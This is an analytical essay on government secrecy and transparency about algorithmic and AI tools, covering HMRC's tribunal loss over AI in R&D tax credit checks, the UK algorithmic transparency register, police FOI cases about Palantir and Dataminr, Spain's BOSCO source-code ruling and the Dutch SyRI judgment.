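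The argument has some logic, but it is stronger if HMRC does not use AI than if it does. Suppose a fraudster thinks there is an even chance that HMRC uses a model to screen claims, and expects a bogus claim to be caught 30% of the time with the model and 20% of the time without it. If HMRC says nothing, the fraudster expects to be caught 25% of the time. If HMRC confirms that it uses a model, that rises to 30%, which ought to deter more fraud, as Elsbury had argued to the ICO. Confirmation would harm HMRC only if it helped the fraudster evade the model, and merely knowing that a model exists is not much help. If HMRC says it has no model, the figure falls to 20%, so silence is most useful to HMRC when it has no model and wants fraudsters to worry that it has one.

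The tribunal answered that HMRC's silence also affects honest people. Companies were receiving odd letters, and HMRC's refusal to explain them strengthened the companies' belief that officers were using AI, perhaps without permission. The tribunal accepted that this undermined trust in HMRC's handling of claims and discouraged legitimate claimants, which defeats the purpose of a tax relief meant to encourage research.

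Elsbury supported this with evidence from his trade. He said HMRC used to challenge 2% to 5% of claims and now challenged about 20%. He knew of small businesses with claims worth £5,000 to £10,000 that had chosen to repay the money with interest because answering HMRC's letters would take too much time and legal advice. Claims had fallen from between 80,000 and 90,000 a year to 66,000 in 2022–23. The panel found it plausible that the drop came as much from honest claimants being discouraged as from fraudsters being deterred.

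The last figure covers 2022–23, and HMRC did not adopt its NCND position until September 2024, so its silence can hardly have caused much of the drop. The figure fits better with Elsbury's wider complaint that HMRC's checks were slow, impersonal and error-prone. According to HMRC's *Research and Development (R&D) Communication Forum Minutes* (2026), claims have continued to fall, while the total cost of the reliefs rose from £6.8 billion in 2022–23 to £8.2 billion in 2024–25. Small claimants seem to be leaving, but these totals would look the same whether honest companies were giving up or bogus ones were being scared off.

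The tribunal's reasoning was stronger when it compared what HMRC and the ICO had said about public information. HMRC argued that enough was already public about its R&D checks to allow a proper debate. The ICO, defending HMRC's refusal to confirm or deny, said it had seen nothing public that undermined HMRC's silence about AI in the R&D team. The tribunal reasoned that if the ICO was right, the public lacked the information it needed to debate HMRC's use of AI there.

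HMRC has been much more open about AI in other parts of its work. In February 2025, while Elsbury's appeal was waiting to be heard, a Treasury minister told Parliament that HMRC used AI tools to predict debt risk and the likelihood that people would pay (Murray, 2025, *Revenue and Customs*). HMRC also confirmed that it uses AI to monitor suspects' social media accounts in criminal investigations, according to the BBC's *HMRC using AI to scour suspected tax cheats' social media*. A tax cheat could act on that second disclosure within minutes by making an account private. Learning that a language model drafts letters would probably be less useful to a cheat. The tribunal could not give the minister's answer much weight, however, because it had to judge the public interest as it stood on 8 January 2024, the date of HMRC's original refusal.

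### Reasons that Elsbury could not read

HMRC had given the ICO a confidential submission, and the tribunal received closed material that Elsbury did not see. He worked from an open bundle of 89 pages. The judgment also has a confidential annex, which contains HMRC's closed arguments and some of the tribunal's reasoning.

Tribunals try to make closed material fairer by giving the excluded side a "gist", a summary that reveals as much as is safe. The gist in the judgment is one sentence, which predictably describes the closed arguments as "a more detailed explanation of HMRC's reasoning for maintaining its NCND stance". Elsbury had to argue that HMRC had no evidence of harm without knowing whether the closed papers contained any. He turned out to be right, but the panel put its reasons for agreeing with him about the causal link in the annex, which he was not allowed to read.

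The tribunal sensibly kept the annex and HMRC's closed submissions confidential for 35 days, or until the end of any appeal, because publishing the closed arguments at once would have revealed the secret before an appeal could restore HMRC's position. The time limit is useful because it ties the secrecy to the appeal it protects. But while the annex stays closed, other requesters cannot learn what was wrong with HMRC's explanation, and other public bodies cannot learn what a better one would look like.

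### What HMRC had to answer, and what it answered

The tribunal ordered HMRC to state, for each of the six parts, whether it held the information. If it did, it had to supply the information or formally refuse and give its grounds. HMRC could face contempt proceedings if it did not comply. Craggs (2025), in *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI in R&D claims*, gave the deadline as 18 September 2025 and reported that the ICO would not appeal.

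The tribunal did not order HMRC to say whether it used AI. HMRC could have complied by returning to its first answer, that it held the information Elsbury requested and was withholding it under section 31(1)(d). That answer would not have shown that HMRC used AI, because even a policy banning chatbots would have fallen within the request. Several summaries made the order sound stronger than it was. Craggs, a tax lawyer, wrote that HMRC had to disclose whether, and if so when, it had used AI in rejecting claims. The accountancy firm Crowe went further and cited "the HMRC officer in the Elsbury case" as evidence that AI makes mistakes.

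The panel found that letters from HMRC to claimants indicated the use of AI. The evidence was uncontested because HMRC was not a party to the appeal and the ICO chose not to attend the hearing. American spellings can come from word processor settings, and people used em dashes long before language models existed. The finding explains why claimants were suspicious, but it does not establish that an officer used AI on any particular claim.

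HMRC eventually gave Elsbury a substantive answer. *HMRC's plans for AI* (Cattell, 2025) relayed a report by the Financial Times, which had seen the reply. HMRC said that the R&D compliance team did not use generative AI in its work on claims and that the technology "was not approved for use in generating taxpayer letters". If this is accurate, silence was especially useful to HMRC, because it had no model to hide and there was some benefit in letting fraudsters think it had one. Its case for silence was then a little better than the tribunal allowed, but silence also kept honest claimants worried about technology that HMRC said it was not using.

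The reply did not settle Elsbury's more serious concern, that officers might be using AI on their own. HMRC had not approved a tool, but officers may have used one anyway. The Financial Times reported suggestions that some caseworkers had used AI without authorisation. *What's the issue with HMRC's use of AI* (2025), published by the accountancy firm Monahans, attributes a similar claim to whistleblowers but gives no names or documents, so the claim is little better than rumour. According to Hussey (2025), in *HMRC now required to disclose whether AI was used in assessing R&D*, the reply gave no details on how HMRC limits informal use. Freedom of information law is poorly suited to uncovering such use because it gives access only to recorded information. An officer who pastes a claim into a chatbot on a personal phone may leave HMRC with no record to disclose.

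By March 2026 HMRC was volunteering much of what it had once refused to confirm. It told a forum of R&D advisers that caseworkers who had completed training could now use Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. It said it was also testing a tool that summarises companies' research reports, but only on cases where its checks were already finished, and never for decisions or contact with claimants. HMRC can fairly say that its tools had changed since 2023. But 16 months before it described the team's tools on a livestream, it had persuaded the ICO that confirming or denying whether the same team used AI would more likely than not damage tax collection.

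HMRC can still withhold details. In *HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC)* (2026), a July decision on a different request about R&D tax credit claims, the ICO again accepted a refusal under section 31(1)(d). This time HMRC had said which information it held and which it did not. The *Elsbury* ruling requires roughly this outcome, in which HMRC discloses whether it holds the information but keeps some of the contents secret.

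The ruling does not bind later tribunals, because it comes from the First-tier Tribunal. Another panel could find it persuasive, or could distinguish it if HMRC called a fraud investigator to explain how criminals adapt to what they learn. Later panels are most likely to follow the requirement for evidence, because it comes from a test that the Court of Appeal has approved.

### When a police force cites national security

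Elsbury won because section 31 requires proof of harm and a weighing of the public interest. A body that can plausibly rely on national security can refuse disclosure more easily.

| Provision | What the body must show to refuse to confirm or deny | Is the public interest weighed? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 31(3), law enforcement | A yes or no would harm, or would be likely to harm, a listed interest such as tax collection or crime prevention | Yes |
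| Section 24(2), national security | Silence is "required", meaning reasonably necessary, to safeguard national security | Yes |
| Section 23(5), security bodies | A yes or no would reveal information that came from, or relates to, a listed security body | No |

If HMRC had relied on section 23(5), its lack of evidence and the distrust among claimants would not have counted. Elsbury could have argued only that an answer would reveal nothing about a security body. The list of those bodies includes the National Crime Agency, which works with local police on organised crime, so a police force that shares an analysis tool with the agency may well be able to rely on the exemption.

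Section 24(2) leaves more room for argument, because the requester can still appeal to the public interest. But the ICO often accepts NCND replies under it on little evidence, as it did in the Network Rail case. In a more recent example, *National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC)* (2026), someone had asked the council, which coordinates policing across Britain, about Dataminr, a company whose AI scans social media and other public sources for early signs of incidents. The council gave an NCND reply under both section 24(2) and section 31(3), and in January 2026 the ICO upheld it under section 24(2).

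The ICO took the opposite view of police replies about Palantir, an American company that sells software for combining and searching large sets of data. In *Chief Constable Surrey Police* (2025), decided on 4 September, it held that neither section 24(2) nor section 31(3) applied. It told the force to say whether it held the information and, if so, to release it or give proper grounds for refusing. It reached the same result that day for Hertfordshire (*Chief Constable Hertfordshire Constabulary*, 2025), Cambridgeshire (*Chief Constable Cambridgeshire Constabulary*, 2025) and Nottinghamshire (ICO, 2025). Because neither exemption applied, the ICO did not have to weigh the public interest in any of these cases.

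The similar replies originated with the police chiefs' council's Central Referral Unit, which advises forces on difficult requests. According to documents obtained by the investigative newsletter Democracy for Sale (*Uncovered*), the unit told forces to neither confirm nor deny holding information about "Palantir software used for covert purposes". British police had meanwhile signed up to a covenant that promises "maximum transparency by default" for AI. The campaign group Big Brother Watch complained to the ICO about the unit's advice in June 2025 (*UK police forces ordered to stay quiet on Palantir contracts*, 2025).

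Central advice has a legitimate purpose, because an NCND reply only protects the forces that use a tool if the others also refuse to answer. But the replies were too broad. The unit's wording concerned covert use, while the four requesters had asked about Palantir in general. The Act lets a body refuse to confirm or deny only "to the extent" that an answer would do harm, so a force could have answered about ordinary uses, such as managing case files, and refused only for covert ones.

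Unlike some other forces, Merseyside Police answered a request for information about Palantir. It said that it did not hold most of the information, and it refused to release a draft data protection assessment for a proposal it had never carried out. In *Chief Constable Merseyside Police* (2025), the ICO found that the draft fell outside the request anyway. Merseyside's answer revealed very little about other forces. If ten of the 43 territorial forces in England and Wales used the software, a truthful "no" from one force would raise the probability that any given one of the others used it from about 23% to about 24%.

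The Palantir and Dataminr decisions may differ because the products do different things. Palantir's software has many uses, so a force that admits to having it reveals little about any operation. Dataminr's alerts have a narrower purpose, and someone planning violence might behave differently online if they knew which police units received them. That distinction would be reasonable, but it does little to help a person whose posts the software has misread.

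## Britain's register of algorithmic tools

Central government departments in Britain have to publish descriptions of the algorithms they use in decisions about people. They fill in a standard template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), which the government publishes on a public register. Readers of the register don't have to request the information, as the taxpayer who wanted to know about HMRC's language models did. But a department may leave a tool off the register if it would answer a request about the tool with a "neither confirm nor deny" (NCND) reply, and nobody outside the department has to approve the omission or be told about it.

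### What departments have to publish

The government launched the standard as a voluntary scheme in November 2021. By February 2023 it had produced explanations of only six tools in current use, according to Public Law Project's *The Tracking Automated Government register* (2023). A year later the government made records mandatory, starting with HMRC and 16 ministerial departments, including the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence. The duty also covers the remaining departments, and arm's-length bodies (agencies at some distance from ministers) that serve the public or regularly deal with it. Councils and police forces can file records voluntarily.

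The standard covers more than AI. Under the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy*, an "algorithmic tool" can be a statistical model or any other complex algorithm. Departments sometimes answer questions about a tool by denying that it is AI, but that would not be enough to keep it off the register. In October 2024, for example, a minister told Parliament that the program that routes visit visa applications "does not use AI", according to Parallel Parliament's *Visas* (2024), a copy of the answer. The policy's examples of tools it covers include one that scores how complex a case is and picks the caseworker accordingly, if this could affect the decision. The policy also counts people of any nationality, anywhere in the world, as members of the public, so it includes visa applicants and asylum seekers.

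A record has two tiers. The first tells the general public in a few sentences what the tool does and why the department uses it, and gives an email address for questions. The second, for journalists, researchers and other officials, names the team and the senior official responsible, describes any supplier, and explains the data, the technical design and the tool's part in the decision. According to the official guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), most teams need three to five hours to write a record once they have the information. Clearance probably takes longer, since the team that runs the tool, the senior official and the press office all have to approve the text.

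No rule sets a publication deadline in days or weeks. The policy requires a record once a tool reaches the pilot stage. The guidance is less clear. One passage calls for publication when a tool "is being piloted and/or deployed", but another limits the register to tools in full production, which gives some support to a department that wants to wait.

### How a department decides what to leave out

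An official first checks whether the rules apply. They exclude any organisation not covered by the Freedom of Information Act, including MI5, MI6 and GCHQ.

If the department and the tool are both in scope, the official imagines that someone has requested the department's full internal record of the tool under the Act. If the department would release the whole record, it publishes it all. If it would black out some parts, it removes those parts or makes them vaguer, and publishes the rest. If it would refuse to confirm or deny that the tool exists, it publishes no record.

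The policy bars the official from using the Act's exemptions for personal data, excessive cost and vexatious requests, because a record describes a tool and a department writes it only once. It also warns against using commercial secrecy too freely, on the grounds that companies selling algorithms to government should expect some openness. One passage misnumbers the exemption for commercial interests as section 23, which is the absolute exemption for the security bodies, but a later passage correctly gives it as section 43.

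According to the policy, a department will rarely be unable to confirm that a tool exists. That may be true, but nobody outside government can check, because nobody can contest the answer to an imagined request. Someone who gets an NCND reply to a real request can go to the ICO and then a tribunal, as the taxpayer did against HMRC. An imagined request has no requester, and the policy does not oblige the department to record its reasons, tell the team that runs the register, or review the decision later. The guidance "highly" recommends that a department complete a record even if it publishes none of it. Such a record would be very useful to an inspector, but the department can ignore the recommendation.

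Suppose a Home Office program gives every lorry arriving at a port a risk score, to help officers choose which to search. It uses customs declarations, past seizures and number-plate cameras. Officers keep stopping one haulage company's lorries, and its owner looks at the register.

| What the owner looks for | Full record | Record with details removed | No record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Scores lorries to help officers choose searches | The same | Nothing |
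| Part in the decision | An officer sees the score and decides | The same | Nothing |
| Data | Customs declarations, past seizures, number-plate cameras | "Data about vehicles and goods", or the word "EXEMPT" and a reason | Nothing |
| Technical design | A model trained on the results of earlier searches | "A statistical model" | Nothing |
| What the owner can do next | Ask whether a camera has confused two number plates | Challenge the score, and request the missing details | Complain about the searches |

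Even the full record would probably not reveal the score at which officers search a lorry, since the template requires only general information. If details are removed, the lorry's owner can still learn from the record that a score exists and who is responsible for it. If there is no record, the owner cannot tell whether the Home Office has no such program, thinks the program is out of scope, has not yet written the record, or has decided to hide it. The owner could still send an actual request and appeal against an NCND reply, but would first have to guess that the program exists.

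The policy's drafters evidently expected the public to know about some tools like this, since their examples of tools that need a record include one for customs searches. The Home Office has also defended keeping the details of immigration tools secret while admitting that the tools exist. One of these, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), helps officials find the next case to work on. The ICO let the department black out parts of documents about it under the exemption for immigration controls. In *Public Law Project v The Information Commissioner* (2023), the First-tier Tribunal dismissed an appeal by the Public Law Project, a legal charity. According to the legal site Casemine's summary of what appears to be the same case, the Home Office could withhold the criteria of an automated triage system because the public interest in law enforcement and immigration control outweighed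 the case for disclosure.

These rulings favour the Home Office, but they also weaken the case for leaving such tools off the register, since the department could protect the criteria without hiding the system. People can also act on knowing only that a tool exists. The news site DIGIT reported that the campaign group Privacy International has complained about IPIC and a second Home Office tool, which reviews electronic monitoring, alleging that they nudge caseworkers into accepting recommendations with little oversight.

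A department can hide a tool more effectively by leaving it off the register than by replying that it neither confirms nor denies having it (NCND). An NCND reply attracts attention, and it conceals the tool only if bodies without the tool give the same reply. Omitting the entry doesn't depend on what other bodies do, because a department without the tool has no entry to publish.

The government could reduce the harm with little risk by publishing how many records departments have withheld in full. If the figure for the whole Home Office were two, a smuggler would learn almost nothing from it, but a member of Parliament would know that somebody ought to inspect two files. The number might reveal too much about a small agency with a single job, but publishing one total for all of central government would avoid that.

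### How many records there are

The register grew slowly after the mandate. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee complained in March 2025 that departments had published only 33 records by that January. The total reached 59 in May, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), and 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, a post on the OECD's AI site. By August 2026 an independent researcher had collected 136 records from 73 public bodies, an average of fewer than two per body (Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*). If each record took five hours to write, one person could have written all 136 in about four months.

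The Home Office and the Ministry of Defence both had records in a batch from 14 bodies in December 2024, according to MLex's *Algo transparency reports issued by UK government departments* (2024). HMRC has published several as well. In Tesseract's count, the technology department and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) have the most records, with six each, and the next four bodies have five each. The Home Office, the Ministry of Defence and HMRC are not among these six bodies, so each had at most five. The Money and Pensions Service, which runs online mortgage calculators, is one of the four bodies with five, so it had published at least as many records as the Home Office, which is responsible for borders, asylum and policing.

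A low count doesn't prove that a department is hiding anything, since nobody outside government knows how many tools it has, and the government may not know either. In February 2026 Ian Murray, a technology minister, told Parliament that "no single mandated reporting mechanism" counts every AI tool in use (Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026)). Without a total, the 136 records could cover nearly all the tools in scope or a small fraction.

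In November 2026, the first page of the register, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, listed 50 records. They included a heat pump calculator and several chatbots, but also tools that assess the risk of reoffending. The only summary that mentioned immigration described software that tribunal judges use to transcribe their decisions.

Several departments have named tools that look for fraud. One entry describes a risk assessment of people who ask for an advance on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Another tool searches for suspicious photographs of home energy installations, and a third, listed in the January copy of the register, looks for anomalies in a trader's VAT returns. The government has told traders that software checks their VAT history, which suggests that merely naming a fraud tool is not normally dangerous. The entries do not prove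 that naming every tool would be safe, because departments presumably published the least sensitive ones first.

### Secret tools and late records

The clearest evidence of delay comes from the DWP. In January 2025, nearly a year after the mandate, somebody asked it for a list of the AI tools it planned to put on the register. The DWP had not yet published any records. Twelve days after the request, it published its first, for a tool that matches medical evidence in benefit claims. It withheld the rest of the list under section 22 of the Freedom of Information Act, a qualified exemption for information that a body already intends to publish.

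The DWP wanted to check each record first and worried that early release would mislead people. It did not argue that the names were dangerous. It blamed some of the delay on changes after the 2024 election and admitted that it had no timetable. In September 2025 the ICO ordered it to release the list. The ICO accepted that the DWP intended to publish the records but found it unreasonable to withhold even the names indefinitely when some of the tools were already in use or close to being used. The requester had specifically mentioned the Universal Credit advances model, and by January 2026 the register included a record of a tool for assessing those advances.

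This was a useful victory over delay, but the same request would not uncover a secret tool, because it covered only tools that the DWP planned to put on the register. If someone asked instead for the tools it had decided to leave off, the department could refuse to confirm or deny that it held the information, and the argument would at last reach the ICO.

Two Home Office asylum tools are missing from the register, and the reason cannot be that their existence is secret. Asylum Case Summarisation uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model to summarise interviews with asylum seekers, and Asylum Policy Search uses it to answer caseworkers' questions about conditions in other countries. The government has published an evaluation of the trials, and a minister has discussed both tools in Parliament. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) reports that the search tool was in full use from July 2025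 and the summarising tool from April 2026, yet neither was on the register in June 2026. Alsherif works for the Open Rights Group, which campaigns against the tools, but the omission is easy to check.

The summarising tool seems plainly in scope, because the exemptions policy gives the example of a language model that summarises submissions from the public for officials who then make decisions. Mistakes in these summaries could also be serious. In the pilot, 9% of the summaries were too flawed to use, and Alsherif and Deen report that applicants are not told about the tool and cannot correct its account of their interview.

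The Home Office does have secrets to protect, but they concern details. It has refused to release the prompt, the standing instructions it gives the summarising model. In June 2026 the ICO also let it withhold information about the evaluation of its asylum AI pilots, because the information related to policy still being developed and others had supplied some of it in confidence (ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026)). Even if both refusals were justified, the department could publish a record with a few fields removed. In April the minister was asked whether the department would publish its assessments of the tools' effects on data protection. He replied that it had not yet confirmed this for either tool, which sounds more like indecision than a considered claim of secrecy (Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026)).

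The asylum tools also raise doubts about the government's best evidence of compliance. The government promised to publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every tool in scope that departments had identified as of March. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that the government kept this promise. But the promise did not cover departments' associated public bodies or any tool that a department had failed to identify. When the Home Office explained why it had not followed the government's February 2025 rules on AI, it referred to the asylum pilots, which suggests that the pilots began before the rules appeared. If so, the tools should have been on the department's list by March.

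Independent lists can also help find gaps. The Public Law Project started its own register in February 2023 with 41 tools and had expanded it to 55 by October. The register covers immigration, benefits, policing and defence, and records where no assessment of discrimination or data protection exists. By August 2024 the charity rated 38 of the 55 tools as low in transparency, 16 as medium and one as high, according to Stuart's post on the welfare rights forum rightsnet, *Updated PLP resource on government’s use of automatic decision making*.

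The comparison of 41 tools with the government's six embarrassed the government, but it does not measure how many departments broke the rules. Records were still voluntary at the time, and the charity included police forces and councils, which remain outside the mandate. An independent list can also include only tools that somebody has found, so it is better at exposing late records than tools that have been kept secret.

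### Enforcement and a possible law

The main penalty for failing to publish is meant to be financial. According to Ian Murray's answer, the standard is a policy and not a law, but a team that wants money for a tool in scope "must commit to publishing" a record before it receives the funds. The instructions to departments are less strict. *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025) requires a team to explain its plans for a record only if the spending request is important or risky enough to need closer review. A team that answers "no" is not automatically rejected but has to give its reasons. The check also happens before the tool is in use, so a team can sincerely promise a record, receive the money and then fall behind on publishing it.

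The previous government opposed putting the standard into law. In a Cabinet Office reply published by Parallel Parliament, it argued that the standard was still developing and that legislation might stop it from keeping up with the technology, but it promised to reconsider once the standard had matured. The template has since changed, with a fourth version in May 2025 that better suits language models bought from outside suppliers. That argument is a reasonable objection to writing the template's fields into an Act of Parliament, but a weak one to a legal duty to publish, since an Act could let ministers set the fields.

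In March 2022 the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee called for such a duty. Its report, *Technology rules?*, recommended making participation mandatory and extending it to all advanced algorithms used in applying the law, which would include those of the police. In February 2024 the government made records mandatory for departments but not for police forces. A joint letter on the standard published by the Public Law Project (2024) cited the committee's report the following month. Later that year Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, introduced a private member's bill that would require public authorities to publish transparency records and impact assessments. The standard was still only a policy when Murray described it in February 2026.

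A law would help most with late records, because a campaign group could ask a court to enforce the duty. It would help much less with secret tools if it copied the present exemptions policy, since a department could still lawfully omit a tool without telling anyone. The government's own guidance gives Parliament grounds for being stricter. In it, the government accepts that fraudsters might exploit details of a tool, but advises that departments can usually manage this risk by taking care over how much they reveal. It also calls obscurity "a weak cyber security defence" against hackers. Neither point rules out secrecy for the rare tool whose existence really is a secret, but a law could require the department to complete that tool's record and file it with an independent supervisor, as the EU plans to do for police and border systems.

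## Spain's benefit software: a security objection to releasing source code

In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to hand over the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides who gets a discount on their electricity bill. Source code is the form of a program that programmers write and can read. BOSCO's existence was already public, and the government had released a description of how it worked. But it had refused to release the code, arguing that this would infringe its copyright and help hackers.

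The discount goes to households that the law classes as vulnerable. They apply to an electricity supplier, which enters their details into BOSCO. The program checks them against government records, including tax and social security data, and shows a green or red flag that the supplier must follow. People who fail the check get no reasons, according to the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025), which decided the case. BOSCO is simpler than most AI because it applies rules from published legislation and does not learn from data. But a mistake in its code affects every applicant in the same circumstances, as it would in an AI system.

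### From the transparency council to the National Court

In September 2018, Civio, a non-profit group that monitors Spanish public bodies, asked for BOSCO's technical specification, test results and source code. The ministry responsible for energy did not reply, which counts as a refusal in Spain. Civio therefore complained to the Transparency Council, which reviews refusals. The ministry then argued that releasing even the specification would endanger national and public security.

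In February 2019 the council rejected the security claims because the ministry had barely tried to justify them. The council accepted the intellectual property objection, but only for the source code, so the ministry had to release the rest. It gave Civio a functional analysis, which describes what the program does, and a set of test cases showing how the program should treat different kinds of applicant.

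According to Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, the group revealed in 2019 that errors in BOSCO were stopping eligible people from getting the discount. It later told the courts that the program had refused widows and asked large families for a form of consent the law did not require. It wanted the code so it could look for other errors.

Civio sued and lost twice. In December 2021 a judge held that the two documents already showed how BOSCO worked and that the allegation of errors was unfounded. The judge added that a public authority made the decision, using BOSCO only as a tool, and that anyone who disagreed could appeal. The right to appeal is little help to an applicant who does not know why the flag was red. Spain's data protection agency has since found, contrary to the judge, that BOSCO itself makes the decision.

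The National Court dismissed Civio's appeal in April 2024. It said the case concerned access to the code, and the lawfulness of the checking procedure was a separate question. By then the government had revived the security objection that the council had rejected, this time with expert evidence.

### The expert evidence

The government's main witness was the head of information technology at the industry ministry, whose unit ran BOSCO. He warned that an attacker with the source code could study it until he found a "zero-day" vulnerability, a flaw that nobody had yet discovered. Antivirus software and security patches would not stop the attack, he said, because their makers would not know about the flaw either, and the ministry's staff might not notice the intrusion. The attacker would then have time to read or alter records of applicants' incomes, disabilities and experience of domestic violence.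 He could also try to break into the ministry's other databases or send fraudulent messages in its name. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) highlights the witness's claim that an attacker could use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

The National Cryptologic Centre, the part of Spain's intelligence service that deals with information security, supplied a second report. The Centre concluded that releasing source code makes any application's vulnerabilities more severe, and that the danger is greater if the application handles classified or sensitive data.

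Civio relied mainly on questioning this evidence. The court heard the ministry's expert with both parties present, and Civio drew up questions for the author of the centre's report. The National Court pointed out that Civio could also have submitted its own technical evidence. The lack of such evidence mattered later because the Supreme Court does not reopen findings of fact, so it had to accept that releasing the code carried some risk.

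Flaws are easier to find with the source code than without it, and a break-in would be more serious than BOSCO's modest task suggests because the program is linked to tax and social security data. But in the passages the courts quoted, neither report identified a weakness in BOSCO or estimated how likely an attack was. The ministry's expert also worried about undiscovered flaws in the operating system and other bought-in products. BOSCO's code might show which of these products the ministry uses, but it would not contain their flaws.

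### The Supreme Court's answer

Under Spain's transparency law, public security and intellectual property are qualified exemptions, and any withholding must be proportionate. The Supreme Court found that the National Court had accepted that releasing the source code posed a security risk without weighing that risk against other interests.

The judges also used the Cryptologic Centre's report against the government. They reasoned that if releasing code makes any application more vulnerable, the same objection applies to every program the state owns. Accepting that objection on its own would have made public security an absolute exemption for source code, which the legislature had not intended.

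The Tribunal Supremo itself then weighed the security risks against the case for disclosure. It found that the government had not described the risks in enough detail, and that they concerned one narrow program, which the government's own lawyers had called auxiliary. The code contained no applicants' data. In favor of disclosure, it noted that BOSCO controlled a benefit for people at risk of energy poverty without giving them reasons, and that no independent authority supervised such programs. A description of what BOSCO was meant to do was not enough, because only the code would show whether the programmers had translated the law correctly. The copyright objection was weaker still, since the state had created the program to carry out a public duty and was not competing in a market. By then, the Transparency Council had changed its mind about algorithms and no longer defended its 2019 decision.

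The judges added that openness can improve security, because officials take more care over code that others will read, and outside experts may spot flaws early. They cited Radar COVID, Spain's contact-tracing app, whose code is public. This argument is more convincing for new software than for BOSCO, which had been in use since 2017 and whose developers probably never expected outsiders to read the code. Outside scrutiny also helps only if someone competent looks at the code and the ministry fixes the flaws they find. The ministry had seven years to do a security review before the handover, and a review would have addressed much of this concern.

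### What the government had to release

The court ordered the government to give Civio the complete source code, but not to publish it. When discussing copyright, the judges suggested precautions such as a ban on passing the code on or a signed promise of confidentiality, but the final order includes none. These precautions would arguably do more for security than for copyright, because hackers cannot study code that Civio doesn't share. But everyone else would have to rely on Civio's account of what it found.

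Civio had also offered to accept only the part of the code that makes the decision. This would have shown whether BOSCO follows the law without necessarily revealing how it identifies users or connects to databases. The government's lawyers replied that their objections applied to the whole program. The Supreme Court granted full access, so it did not need to rule on partial release. For a more sensitive system, partial release is probably the most promising compromise.

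Civio won its case, but according to its *Management Report 2025*, the government had still not delivered the code by the end of 2025. Civio made enforcing the judgment one of its aims for 2026. It counted 324 cases between 2015 and March 2025 in which central government had not complied with a transparency ruling, so the delay is not unusual.

The judgment is less helpful to someone who wants the code of a police or defence system. The transparency law has separate exemptions for national security, defence and the investigation of offences. These are also qualified, so the police could not refuse just by claiming that releasing code is always dangerous. But the judges accepted that confidentiality and computer security should come first where the circumstances of a case require it, and several of the facts that helped Civio might be missing. A break-in to a police intelligence system could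 expose informants. If an independent authority already inspected the system, the government could argue that the public had less need of the code. Laws with their own rules on access also take precedence over the transparency law, so classified systems may not be subject to this balancing of interests at all.

The police could also argue that suspects would use the code to avoid detection. That argument played no real part in the BOSCO case, because published law sets out the conditions for the discount.

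### The Dutch fraud model that nobody could check

The Dutch government did make the evasion argument, about SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie). This system combined records from different public bodies to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud or breaking labour law. It could use 17 categories of data, and the judges found it hard to think of any personal data these did not cover. The system gave a person points for each risk indicator, with more points for rarer ones, and anyone who reached a cut-off score became a potential hit. Officials reviewed the hits and could then file a risk report, which might stay on a register for two years. The law did not require them to tell the person.

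Civil society organisations, including the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, sued to stop SyRI. The government refused to disclose the indicators and the risk model because people could then adjust their behaviour. It did not show them to the court either. The Hague District Court wrote in *ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878* (2020) that it could not verify the government's description of SyRI as a simple decision tree.

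The court accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify such a system, and it did not reject the claim that people would adapt. It considered whether the legislation fairly balanced fighting fraud against the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It found that people could hardly defend themselves against a risk report without knowing how the model worked. Without that knowledge, no one could check whether the model singled out poor people or immigrants, which was a real danger because the government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts.

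The judges accepted that a model could stay secret if the law contained "further legal safeguards to compensate for this lack of insight". The safeguards in the SyRI legislation were too weak. No independent body reviewed a whole project before it began, and the members of the committee that advised on projects came from agencies with an interest in catching fraud. The data protection authority monitored only in general terms afterwards. In February 2020 The Hague District Court therefore held that the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" and that the legislation behind it had no binding effect.

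The SyRI claimants had also asked for the risk models. The court refused because they could seek the models through a separate administrative procedure and because the unlawfulness of the legislation did not oblige the government to disclose anything. They won their case without learning how SyRI worked. Civio won the right to read BOSCO's code but got no ruling on whether BOSCO was lawful.

These results differ because the courts applied different tests. A right to obtain documents depends on whether the government has a good enough reason to withhold them, and the Spanish government's reason was too vague. A challenge under Article 8 can succeed even if the reason for secrecy is good, because the court also asks what protects people from a system they cannot examine. The remedies also differ. Spain can hand over the code and keep using BOSCO unchanged, whereas the Netherlands could not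 keep using SyRI under the old legislation but could in principle pass a new law that kept the model secret and added independent checks.

### Existence, decision rules and code

The evasion argument is weakest as a reason to hide that a system exists, as the HMRC case showed. Dutch law required the government to announce each SyRI project in its official gazette before the project started, so people committing fraud could learn about it in advance. The government evidently thought SyRI would work despite this warning.

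For decision rules, the strength of the argument depends on what the rules are. BOSCO's rules are the legal conditions for a benefit, which people are supposed to know. SyRI's indicators were signs of possible fraud, which a cheat who knew them could try to hide. For example, the government cited a bank balance that grows very fast within a year, which a cheat could avoid by keeping the money somewhere else. Other indicators are much harder to avoid, such as the government's example of several people at one address receiving housing allowance for a different address, when only one of them could be entitled to it. The only sure way to avoid that indicator is to stop making the false claims, so publishing it would probably reduce fraud.

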